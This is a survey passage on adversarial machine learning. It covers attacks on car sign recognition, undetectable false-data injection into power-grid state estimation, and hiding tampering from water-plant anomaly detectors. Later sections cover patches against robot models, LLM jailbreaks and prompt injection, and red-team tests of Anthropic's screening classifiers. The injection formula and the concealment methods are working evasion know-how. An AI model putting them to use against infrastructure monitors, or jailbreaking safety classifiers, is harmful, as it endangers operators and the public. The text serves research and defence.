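Most of these attacks targeted models that researchers had trained or downloaded themselves. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its altered speed-limit signs, designed without access to the model, fooled a car's sign recognition in real driving conditions.

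Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands popular in the United States. They used RP2, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector and had already transferred between academic models. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers.

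The attacks used stickers designed on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and placed on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. The cars passed each sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on an empty rooftop car park in sunny weather. An attack succeeded if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

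Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two succeeded every time, both by hiding a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. FTE failed on all four cars, though its designers had reported success on an unnamed commercial car.

Wang and colleagues found that three of the cars kept signs in memory after detecting them. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. The three cars still reacted as if the sign were there. An attacker therefore needs only one false detection to make such a car register a nonexistent sign, but must prevent detection during the whole approach to hide a real one.

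If a car passes through m stretches of road, each long enough for it to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds with probability qⱼ in stretch j, the chances are:

hiding a real sign = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_m

creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − q₁) · (1 − q₂) · … · (1 − q_m)

With five stretches and a 50% chance of success in each, an attack that hides a sign succeeds about 3% of the time, and one that creates a false sign succeeds about 97% of the time. Earlier papers would have reported 50% for both because they averaged over frames. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers 30 metres in about 2.7 seconds, which gives about three stretches if the car needs a second to memorise a sign, and more if it needs less.

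Wang and colleagues applied this calculation to attacks with full knowledge of the model. The last column averages over several speeds and memorisation times.

| Attack | Average success over distances | Sign hidden for the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB can also create false signs. The same calculation gives this attack an 87.6% chance of success with full knowledge of the model and 64.2% when it has to transfer between models. The road tests covered only hiding signs, so they provide little evidence about creating false ones, which may be easier.

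Memory explains only part of the failures, because every attack failed on the car that did not store detected signs, and the only car the attacks fooled did store them. The stickers must have failed on most of the cars for another reason, probably because the cars' models differed too much from the surrogates. The formula for hiding treats the stretches as independent, but a sticker that works at 20 metres is more likely to work at 15, so the true chance of hiding a sign may be higher than the formula gives.

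Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts all sales of five brands, although a brand may use different systems in different models. Yan and Yin (2025) call adversarial examples "a huge risk" to automated driving in their review of a decade of research, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*. The road tests support only the narrower claim that cheap stickers can reliably disable one function of some cars, and that an attacker without access to a car would struggle to predict which cars are affected. A missing symbol on the display leads to an accident only if the driver, or the software that controls the car, relied on it.

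### False data in power grids

Operators of power grids have long used a statistical test to catch faulty meters, and researchers showed how to evade it before they turned to learned detectors. An operator cannot measure everything in a grid directly, so software estimates its state from the available readings. In the simplified linear model of a grid, the readings z depend on the state x as follows:

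z = Hx + e

The state x usually consists of voltage angles, whose differences determine how much power flows along each line. The matrix H describes how the lines connect, and e is measurement error. There are more readings than unknowns, so the software finds the estimate x̂ that fits them best by least squares:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The software then computes the residual, r = z − Hx̂, the difference between the readings and the values predicted from the estimate, and raises a bad-data alarm if the residual is too large.

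Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can change the estimate without changing the residual. The attacker chooses any error c to introduce into the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is:

x̂′ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

The new residual is:

r′ = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

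The residual is unchanged, so the test cannot detect the attack at any threshold. The attacker does not need to know the true state or the measurement errors.

For example, suppose a small grid has two unknown angles, x₁ and x₂, and three meters that measure x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The true readings are 3, 1 and 2. If the attacker changes the first reading to 4, the three are no longer consistent. The best estimate is then x₁ = 3.67 and x₂ = 1.33, and each reading differs from the estimate by 0.33. If the attacker also changes the third reading to 3, the readings fit exactly and the operator concludes that x₁ is 4. Here c = (1, 0) and a = (1, 0, 1).

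The attacker needs to know H and to control the right meters. With m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls k meters cannot change the other m − k readings, and each of those puts one condition on c. If there are fewer conditions than unknowns, a suitable c always exists, so any set of more than m − n meters is enough, which in the example means any two of the three.

The same calculation shows how to stop the attack. If the operator secures n meters whose readings alone determine the whole state, the only c that leaves those readings unchanged is zero. In the example, securing any two meters is enough. The proof is exact only for the linear model. Power flows in a real grid are nonlinear, so the same change to the readings leaves some residual, which grows with the size of the error the attacker introduces.

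This evasion attack targeted a formula that engineers had written entirely by hand. Machine-learning anomaly detectors for industrial plants also check whether readings from one physical process are consistent with each other, but they learn the relationships from data.

### Learned detectors in water plants

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) presents attacks on anomaly detectors, using data from water distribution. In a water plant, local controllers read the sensors and report to a central computer. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Operators train it only on normal readings, so it reproduces those well and abnormal ones badly. It raises an alarm when its squared error, averaged over all sensors and usually over several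 consecutive readings, exceeds a threshold.

The attacker has already interfered with the plant, for example by switching off a pump, and wants to hide the effects by altering the reported readings. Suppose a detector monitors four sensors and its errors are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The average squared error is 0.21, which exceeds the alarm threshold of 0.1. If the attacker can reduce the last error to 0.4 without affecting the others, the average falls to about 0.05 and the detector raises no alarm. Altering the few readings with the largest errors may therefore be enough to hide the attack.

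An obvious method is to replay recordings from a normal day. This works if the attacker controls every sensor, but when the attacker controlled less than 95% of them, it caused more alarms than the original attack because the recorded water levels did not match the current flows.

Erba and colleagues tried two better methods. An attacker who knows the detector can take the reading with the largest error, try other values within its normal range, keep whichever lowers the error, and repeat until the detector would no longer raise the alarm. An attacker who does not know the detector cannot safely query it, because a failed query might raise the alarm. This attacker records normal traffic and trains another autoencoder on it, which turns abnormal readings into plausible ones within milliseconds. A final step enforces simple physical rules, such as that a pump is either on or off and has zero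 speed when off.

The experiments used simulated data from a network with 43 sensors and real data from WADI, a water-distribution testbed in Singapore. WADI provided readings from 82 sensors every second, including two days with 15 physical attacks. Without concealment, the detector flagged 68% of the readings taken during attacks. Altering the readings of 4 of the 82 sensors reduced this to 12%. Readings from the second method also evaded detectors with two other neural-network designs, and both methods ran fast enough to work live on a real testbed.

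Flagging 12% of readings may still be enough to catch an attack. If the flags were spread evenly, a ten-minute attack on WADI would produce more than a minute of alarms. But the flags could also be concentrated in a few of the 15 attacks, leaving the others undetected, and the overall percentage does not show which is the case.

An attacker is limited mainly by which sensors they can reach. Pumping stations and reservoirs can be kilometres apart, and someone who breaks into one local controller can alter only the sensors connected to it. Erba and colleagues therefore also tested attackers who could read and change only a single station's data. Concealment became less effective as the attacker had access to fewer sensors.

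Erba and colleagues argue that adversarial training does not apply to these detectors, because the operators have no attack examples to train on. Authenticating every sensor reading would stop the attack at the plant, but many industrial devices are decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption. Authentication would also not help if the attacker broke into the computer that runs the detector.

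### Robots with vision-language-action models

Recent work extends physical attacks to robots that use vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA model receives a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs the robot's next movement. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, describes each movement with seven numbers and picks each number from 256 possible values. Choosing a movement therefore amounts to seven classifications, so an attacker can use much the same methods as against an image classifier.

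*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) placed a small coloured patch within the camera's view. One version of the attack pushes the robot's movements as far as possible from the correct ones, and another steers it along a chosen path. In simulated tasks, the patches reduced the success rate by up to 100%. A robot is in some ways an easier target than a car that reads signs, because the attacker does not need to produce any particular wrong answer. For example, a gripper fails if it closes 5 centimetres to the left of a cup. Each wrong movement also changes what the camera sees next, so errors can build up.

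Attackers can also alter the instruction given to a robot. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025) showed that adding text to the instruction at the start of a task could make common VLA models output almost any movement. The effect often lasted for many steps.

Engineers can limit the damage from an adversarial patch with controls outside the model, such as a fixed maximum speed or a zone that a robot arm may not leave. These controls work however badly the patch misleads the model, as long as they use sensors that the attacker has not tampered with. They do not prevent errors within those limits, such as a robot dropping a cup.

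## Do real attackers work this way? Practice, standards and law

Researchers, not criminals, carried out the best-documented evasions of commercial products, including the Cylance bypass and the tests on production cars. Criminals regularly get past spam filters and malware detectors, but not necessarily with the methods in the academic literature. Since 2018, critics within the field have argued that many of its papers defend against kinds of attackers that have not been seen in practice.

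### Who needs an invisible change?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues sorted attackers by what their input must preserve and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker's input must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Look identical to a given original | None found |
| Keep the content of a given original | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
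| Look or sound genuine | A voicemail that secretly gives commands to a voice assistant |
| Carry some chosen content | Spam or malware |
| Nothing in particular | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Almost every defence paper they surveyed assumed something close to the first row, with a randomly chosen original and a limit on how much the attacker could change it. But someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or add a wide border, because the viewers only want to see the fight. Subtle changes often help an attacker, for example by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't make them can usually fall back on visible ones.

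The motivating examples in defence papers had the same problem. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Malware authors write their own programs, so they have no reason to start from a randomly chosen file or to limit how many of the detector's features they change.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, then the best defence against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. The attacker could change background pixels by any amount but had to leave the digit and its immediate surroundings intact. Accuracy fell to 0%, although people could still read every digit. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, in a median of six queries. The network's claimed robustness covered only changes of up to 0.3, so neither result contradicts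 it.

An even simpler attack is to submit unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on such inputs. Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images, compared with 4.8% for an undefended one. The attack would take about 8 attempts on average against the defended network, rather than 21.

### The case for testing small changes anyway

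Carlini and colleagues give the usual reply that resistance to small changes is a necessary test, because a classifier that fails it can't be secure against an attacker with more freedom.

The logic holds for a claim of security against every possible attack, but few products need that. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an imperfect malware detector is still useful if evading it costs more than the attacker stands to gain. They add that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the norm-bounded problem as an easy-to-evaluate toy problem and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. Training directly against the chosen norm turned out to work best, but it did not carry over.

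Goodfellow was one of the critics, but he disagreed with his co-authors about the attacker who waits for a mistake. In a passage of the paper, he argues that security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. For example, the fast gradient sign method produces only one altered image for each original, but an undefended model will very probably misclassify it. He suggests choosing between models by estimating how often attackers will be present.

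We can apply this to the two CIFAR-10 networks. Suppose a share p of all inputs comes from an attacker using PGD, and the ordinary network misclassifies all of these. The defended network is more accurate overall if:

87.3(1 − p) + 45.8p > 95.2(1 − p)

This holds when p is above about 15%. For most photo services, the share of attacks is probably far lower. A spam filter may well receive that much hostile mail, but the calculation would apply only if spammers used something like PGD.

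One argument for studying small changes to images is that they test a model's quality, even if no attacker would use them. If a change is too small to alter what a picture shows, a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. These mistakes are easy to count because the altered image keeps the original's label, so nobody has to check it by hand. Gilmer and colleagues accept this as a good reason for the research and suggest that more researchers present their papers as contributions to machine learning instead of security.

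### What companies see

The criticism so far concerns what attackers would plausibly do, but *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) looked for evidence of what they actually do. The team included industry researchers, and the project began after a 2022 seminar where participants from companies said that "real attackers guess".

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 samples, which human experts had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small subset of the rest and found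 simple tricks that attackers have known for decades.

The phishing sample probably misses some successful attacks because it contains pages close to the decision boundary. An attacker with a good surrogate would aim for a page that the detector confidently accepts, and such a page would never reach the experts. The incident database has a similar gap because it depends on someone noticing and reporting an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

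A second case study describes Facebook's spam detector, which combines machine learning with other methods in several layers. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as large numbers of queries, and deep learning matters most in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made a difference. An attack on the neural network alone would leave the other layers in place. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already argued that researchers should treat the matter as a systems security problem, because the adversarial examples they usually study are not a significant concern for deployed systems.

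The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A real criminal might prefer the faster method, since 288 extra queries may be less of a burden than the additional working time.

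Academic papers rarely consider this trade-off. Apruzzese and colleagues went through all 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Of these, 78 studied only deep learning, three gave a cost in money, and none measured the human effort involved.

Guessing may also differ less from computing gradients than the title suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to decide which changes to try, but notes that an attacker could run much the same search by choosing changes at random. The success of randomly chosen code in McFadden and colleagues' Android study supports this. Research with gradients can therefore reveal weaknesses that a patient attacker would find without using gradients.

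### Surveys of practitioners

Surveys suggest that companies have been poorly prepared for attacks on machine learning but have not seen evasion as their most pressing problem. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations. Staff at 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Overall, the interviewees worried more about poisoning than about adversarial examples.

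Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) and compared their answers with the assumptions behind the six most-studied kinds of attack. Each kind was possible against some systems in use, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information about the model or its data that outsiders could rarely get.

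These surveys measure what practitioners know and worry about. A company whose detector misses an attack may never find out, so low concern is only weak evidence that attacks are rare.

### The cost of a flagged query

Papers on black-box attacks usually measure cost by the number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that queries do not all cost the same. A social network hardly notices one more holiday photograph, but it may suspend an account that keeps uploading images its filter blocks. They propose this measure:

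cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, each of which has a small cost c₀. Q_flagged is the number of queries that the classifier labels as bad, each of which has a much larger extra cost c_flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues counted both kinds of query for attacks on ImageNet photographs that see only the classifier's label. A query counted as flagged if the classifier still gave it the label the attacker wanted to avoid. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach a typical change of 10 under ℓ2 or 8/255 under ℓ∞. The last column gives results for versions of the attacks that they redesigned to avoid flagged queries.

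| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged queries | Flagged after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 686 |
| Boundary | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 | not redesigned |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 | about 840 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 | about 610 |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 | about 100 |

The redesign changes how an attack finds the decision boundary between a harmless image and the one the attacker wants to get past the classifier. Suppose there are 10,000 possible positions along the line between the two images. Repeated halving finds the boundary in about 14 queries, and the classifier flags about half of them. Moving one position at a time from the harmless image may take thousands of queries, but the classifier flags only the last one. A compromise is to take up to 100 large steps and then up to 100 small ones, with two queries flagged.

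The original ℓ2 attacks rank the same whether we count all queries or only flagged ones, but redesigning them to reduce flagged queries changes the ranking. OPT, one of the oldest of these attacks, is also one of the least efficient because it measures the full distance to the boundary in every direction it tries. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump save queries by testing a single point in most directions, but the classifier flags about half of those points, and the attacker can't avoid this without already knowing where the boundary is. OPT's full measurements can use the step-by-step search, so the attacker learns much more from each flagged query. The redesigned OPT therefore needs fewer flagged queries than the original HopSkipJump, and a version of HopSkipJump that uses OPT's measurements needs the fewest of the ℓ2 attacks.

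The redesigned HopSkipJump reduces flagged queries by making more than a million unflagged ones, compared with about 800 for the original. If a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, the redesigned attack's total cost is equivalent to about 1,750 flagged queries, against 955 for the original. If it costs 10,000 times as much, the redesigned attack's total falls to about 720, less than the original's. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that the true ratio is between these values. They conclude that ℓ2 attacks of this kind may not be worth their cost against real security systems.

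RayS gives a clearer result, because its redesigned version makes only a few more queries in total. Debenedetti and colleagues tested both versions on a commercial detector of pornographic images, with changes of up to about 32 brightness steps. The original attack needed 172 flagged queries and the redesigned version needed 79. Facebook restricts an account for a day after seven violations, so an attacker who abandons each account after its seventh would need 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the redesigned one. The detector was a paid service meant to receive such images, and it does not penalise users for submitting them, so the test did not show whether a social network would notice the attack in other ways.

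Published query counts may also be too low. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on commercial cloud services work less well than earlier papers claimed, including papers that reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. It attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers test attacks.

### Attackers who get no answer

A network intrusion detection system watches traffic and alerts administrators when something looks like an attack. Outsiders do not see these alerts, so a label-only attack has no labels to work with. In a draft released in March 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reviewed research on evading such systems published since 2022. They consider an attack practical only if it meets these conditions:

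- The attacker has no inside knowledge of the model.
- The attack changes real network packets instead of the feature vector.
- The changed packets remain valid, so the network still delivers them.
- The traffic still does the harm the attacker intended.

Most of the research fails the second condition because it alters feature vectors, which an outsider can't reach. Changing the packets instead is difficult because many features depend on one another. For example, an attacker can't make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. Other features describe the victim's replies, which the attacker doesn't control. If the attacker writes a false length into a packet's header, the receiving computer will discard the packet. The attacker also has to guess which features the system uses.

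Some papers avoid the feedback problem by assuming that the attacker has broken into the detection system and can read its output. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that such an attacker could try different changes until one worked, and that the break-in would be a bigger problem for the organisation than adversarial examples.

ElShehaby and Matrawy identify three attacks that come close to being practical. The first adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets and requires no knowledge of the detector. This is easy, but it can make the traffic more suspicious. In the second, the attacker infers the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times and processor use, but these also vary for unrelated reasons, and the long observation gives administrators time to notice. In the third, the attacker trains a surrogate on traffic collected from infected computers, but the attack's designers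 assumed access to half of the target's training data. The conclusion that evasion "remains impractical" is therefore a judgement about the attacks published so far, and elShehaby and Matrawy say that these three could still be dangerous.

They also tested whether regular retraining would protect a detector. They trained two neural networks and a linear SVM on a public dataset of network traffic from 2018, and retrained them each day on a mixture of old and new data. Gradient attacks calculated for the current model sharply reduced its accuracy, but when the same attacks were used one day later, after retraining, every model's accuracy was above 90%.

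The experiment covered only three days, and the attacker never tried to make the changes transfer to the next model. Results from malware detection are less encouraging, since monthly updates alone did little to protect McFadden and colleagues' Android detectors. But their attacker could query the current detector, which an outsider can't do with an intrusion detection system. Retraining may therefore mainly protect systems that already give the attacker no feedback.

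*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) agrees that gradient attacks are impractical against machine-learning network intrusion detection systems. It also states that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using them, but it takes this point from earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues and adds no new data on incidents.

### Standards and law

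Official documents nevertheless treat evasion as an established threat. The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes it a separate category and lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the most promising defences. It provides a common vocabulary but does not require anyone to use these defences.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that lists evasion among its techniques. ATLAS grew out of a list that MITRE, Microsoft and others published in 2020. Many of its case studies are demonstrations by researchers, such as the Cylance bypass, but some involve criminals. In one, two people in China fooled a government tax system's face recognition by feeding it video made from purchased photographs, then used the access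 to issue fake invoices worth about $77 million. They did not need to compute gradients, which is consistent with the findings of Apruzzese and colleagues.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Their providers must take measures, "where appropriate", against attacks that include data poisoning and "adversarial examples or model evasion". The article sets no perturbation budget, attack method or minimum robust accuracy, so providers still have to decide which attackers are realistic for their products.

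Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amending law has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Ordinary spam filters and malware detectors are generally not high-risk under the Act, so Article 15 does not cover most of the classifiers that criminals have been trying to evade longest.

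## 2023 to 2026: from classifiers to language models

Spam filters, malware detectors and road-sign readers choose from a fixed list of labels. A large language model instead writes text in reply to the text it receives, and its developers train it to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people could try to get around this training. Many researchers who had worked on image classifiers turned to language models. They included Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the image defences.

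### What the new attacks share with evasion

Jailbreaks and prompt injections resemble evasion attacks in that the attacker crafts an input for a model that has already been trained. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, where someone else plants instructions in a web page or email that the model reads on the user's behalf.

Jailbreaks differ from attacks on image classifiers mainly in that the attacker has no original input to stay close to. An attack on an image classifier might start from a photograph of a cat, and researchers limit how much the photograph can change so that "cat" stays the correct answer. A language model should never give instructions for a chemical weapon, whatever the prompt looks like, so there is no similar reason to limit the prompt. In Gilmer and colleagues' classification of attackers, a jailbreak belongs with spam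 and malware, which can take any form that carries the attacker's chosen content.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including Carlini and Tramèr, argue that this freedom has made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. They warn that another decade of research may produce no meaningful progress, since even the simpler image problem remains largely unsolved. The paper first appeared in February 2025 and was part of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

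| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Success of an attack | The output differs from a fixed label | Someone judges the output harmful |
| Limit on the attacker | No pixel changes by more than 8/255 | Any text, and sometimes changes to the model itself |
| Search for the worst case | Follow the gradient of the loss | Often trial and error by experts |
| Measure of robustness | Accuracy on a test set | Grades, usually from another language model |
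| Cost of a defence | Lower accuracy on unaltered images | Refused requests or lost abilities across countless tasks |
| Model under test | Often a public network that stays the same | Often a commercial service that changes without notice |

The first difficulty is that "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched the model's reply for certain phrases, and later ones used a second language model to judge it. People without expert knowledge also struggle to judge replies, because they can't tell whether bomb instructions would work. Some harmful outputs don't reveal a weakness in the model. For example, a model that repeats a dangerous passage the user has just typed gives the user no new information.

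The second difficulty is finding the strongest attack. Mądry and colleagues' formula for adversarial training needs a set of allowed changes and a loss to maximise. For a language model, the set contains every possible text, and nobody can write down a loss that measures harm. Researchers can maximise a rough substitute for that loss, but a text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker can't change it by a tiny amount in the direction of the gradient. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting searches for attacks as extremely inefficient and close to random, and say that human experts often find better ones.

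Defenders therefore can't train against the worst case. Without a meaningful measure of distance between prompts, they also can't certify robustness within a given distance, as randomised smoothing does for images. As with image classifiers, adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences of language models.

The third difficulty is measuring the result. Judges based on language models make mistakes, and some count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. A judge can also overrate a defence that works in a similar way. Suppose 20 attacks produce harmful answers and the judge detects 15 of them. A filter similar to the judge might block exactly those 15. The measured success rate then falls to zero, although five attacks still work.

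Measuring how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness is also hard, since a model can be perfectly safe by refusing every request, which makes it useless. When a company changes a model without saying so, nobody can repeat an earlier test. Croce and Hein could re-test Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network three years later because it was public and had not changed.

Prompt injection fits the argument less well. Rando and colleagues list defining success among its difficulties, but they also write that the attacker's goal is often clear. If the goal is to make an assistant send an email, a test can check whether it did. They cite a simulated environment that measures success this way, though adding new tasks to it takes a lot of work. The attacker's freedom and the difficulty of finding the strongest attack remain problems.

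### Objections to the argument

One objection is that researchers chose a harder problem because it matters more. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that attackers limited to small perturbations were unrealistic, and attackers who may write anything are much closer to what they wanted. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real vulnerability can be worthwhile even if nobody can define the harm precisely. They ask researchers to say whether a paper studies real security or aims at scientific understanding, and they recommend narrow, formal problems for scientific understanding.

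Other researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images. An image classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways, so it is still difficult to check that it never reveals that knowledge.

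A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack. The researchers think this may be true of typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the strongest ones and say that poor evaluations make any progress hard to confirm.

Their contrast also depends partly on their choice of image classifiers as the old problem. Malware authors have never had a perturbation budget either, but researchers could run an evasive file in a sandbox to check whether it did harm. Nobody can safely test instructions for a chemical weapon this way, so researchers have to grade the written answer instead.

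Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) published a similar diagnosis the same month. They argue that image research lost years to improvised defences that looked effective until someone evaluated them properly, and that research on language models risks repeating the mistake. But they are more hopeful, and propose dividing the problem into simpler parts that researchers can measure and compare. They also see classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs as an opportunity that image research lacked.

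### Screening classifiers

A screening classifier decides whether to allow or block a conversation, much as a spam filter does with a message. It chooses between these two labels by comparing a score with a threshold, so getting past it is an evasion attack in the original sense.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and now employs Rando and Carlini. The developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many examples of both kinds, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and stops it if the score passes the threshold.

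To define success, the developers focused on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that each get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a subject. An automated grader compared each answer with a list of details expected in a full one. In the main test, an answer counted if it had at least half as much detail as one from an unguarded model.

This makes results countable, but the 50% threshold is a choice. An answer with 45% of the details counts as a failed attack even if it contains the one detail the attacker needed.

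### What the developers measured

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a model guarded by an early version of their classifiers. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none got answers to all ten questions at the required level of detail. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the developers trained another that needed less computation and tested it on 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The later version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%, but the 3,000 hours of human testing were on the early version.

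A public trial followed in February 2025, with 339 participants and eight questions. The system held for five days, after which four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Participants got feedback from the automated grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the trial, whereas in normal use it could update them or investigate users who repeatedly triggered them.

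Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the prompt, and then reduced the computation required. In the final design, a linear probe checks every exchange. While a language model writes, each of its layers computes intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, as a linear spam filter does with words. This takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one open model, the probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

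The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 · (probe's score) + 0.45 · (classifier's score)

The table compares four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real queries refused | Computation, relative to first design |
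|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system needs only about 1% as much computation as running the model. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% refusal figure from 2025. Refusals fell by about a third relative to the older design in the same study.

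The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but if attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The comparison is also imperfect because the guarded models, questions and rewards differed between the tests.

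Testers found no universal jailbreak of the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. Testers in the third design's reward programme found none either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools. Attackers with the same skill and tools might also break the final design.

Attacks that get past a classifier also make the language model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to a test of difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

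### Disputes over a released model

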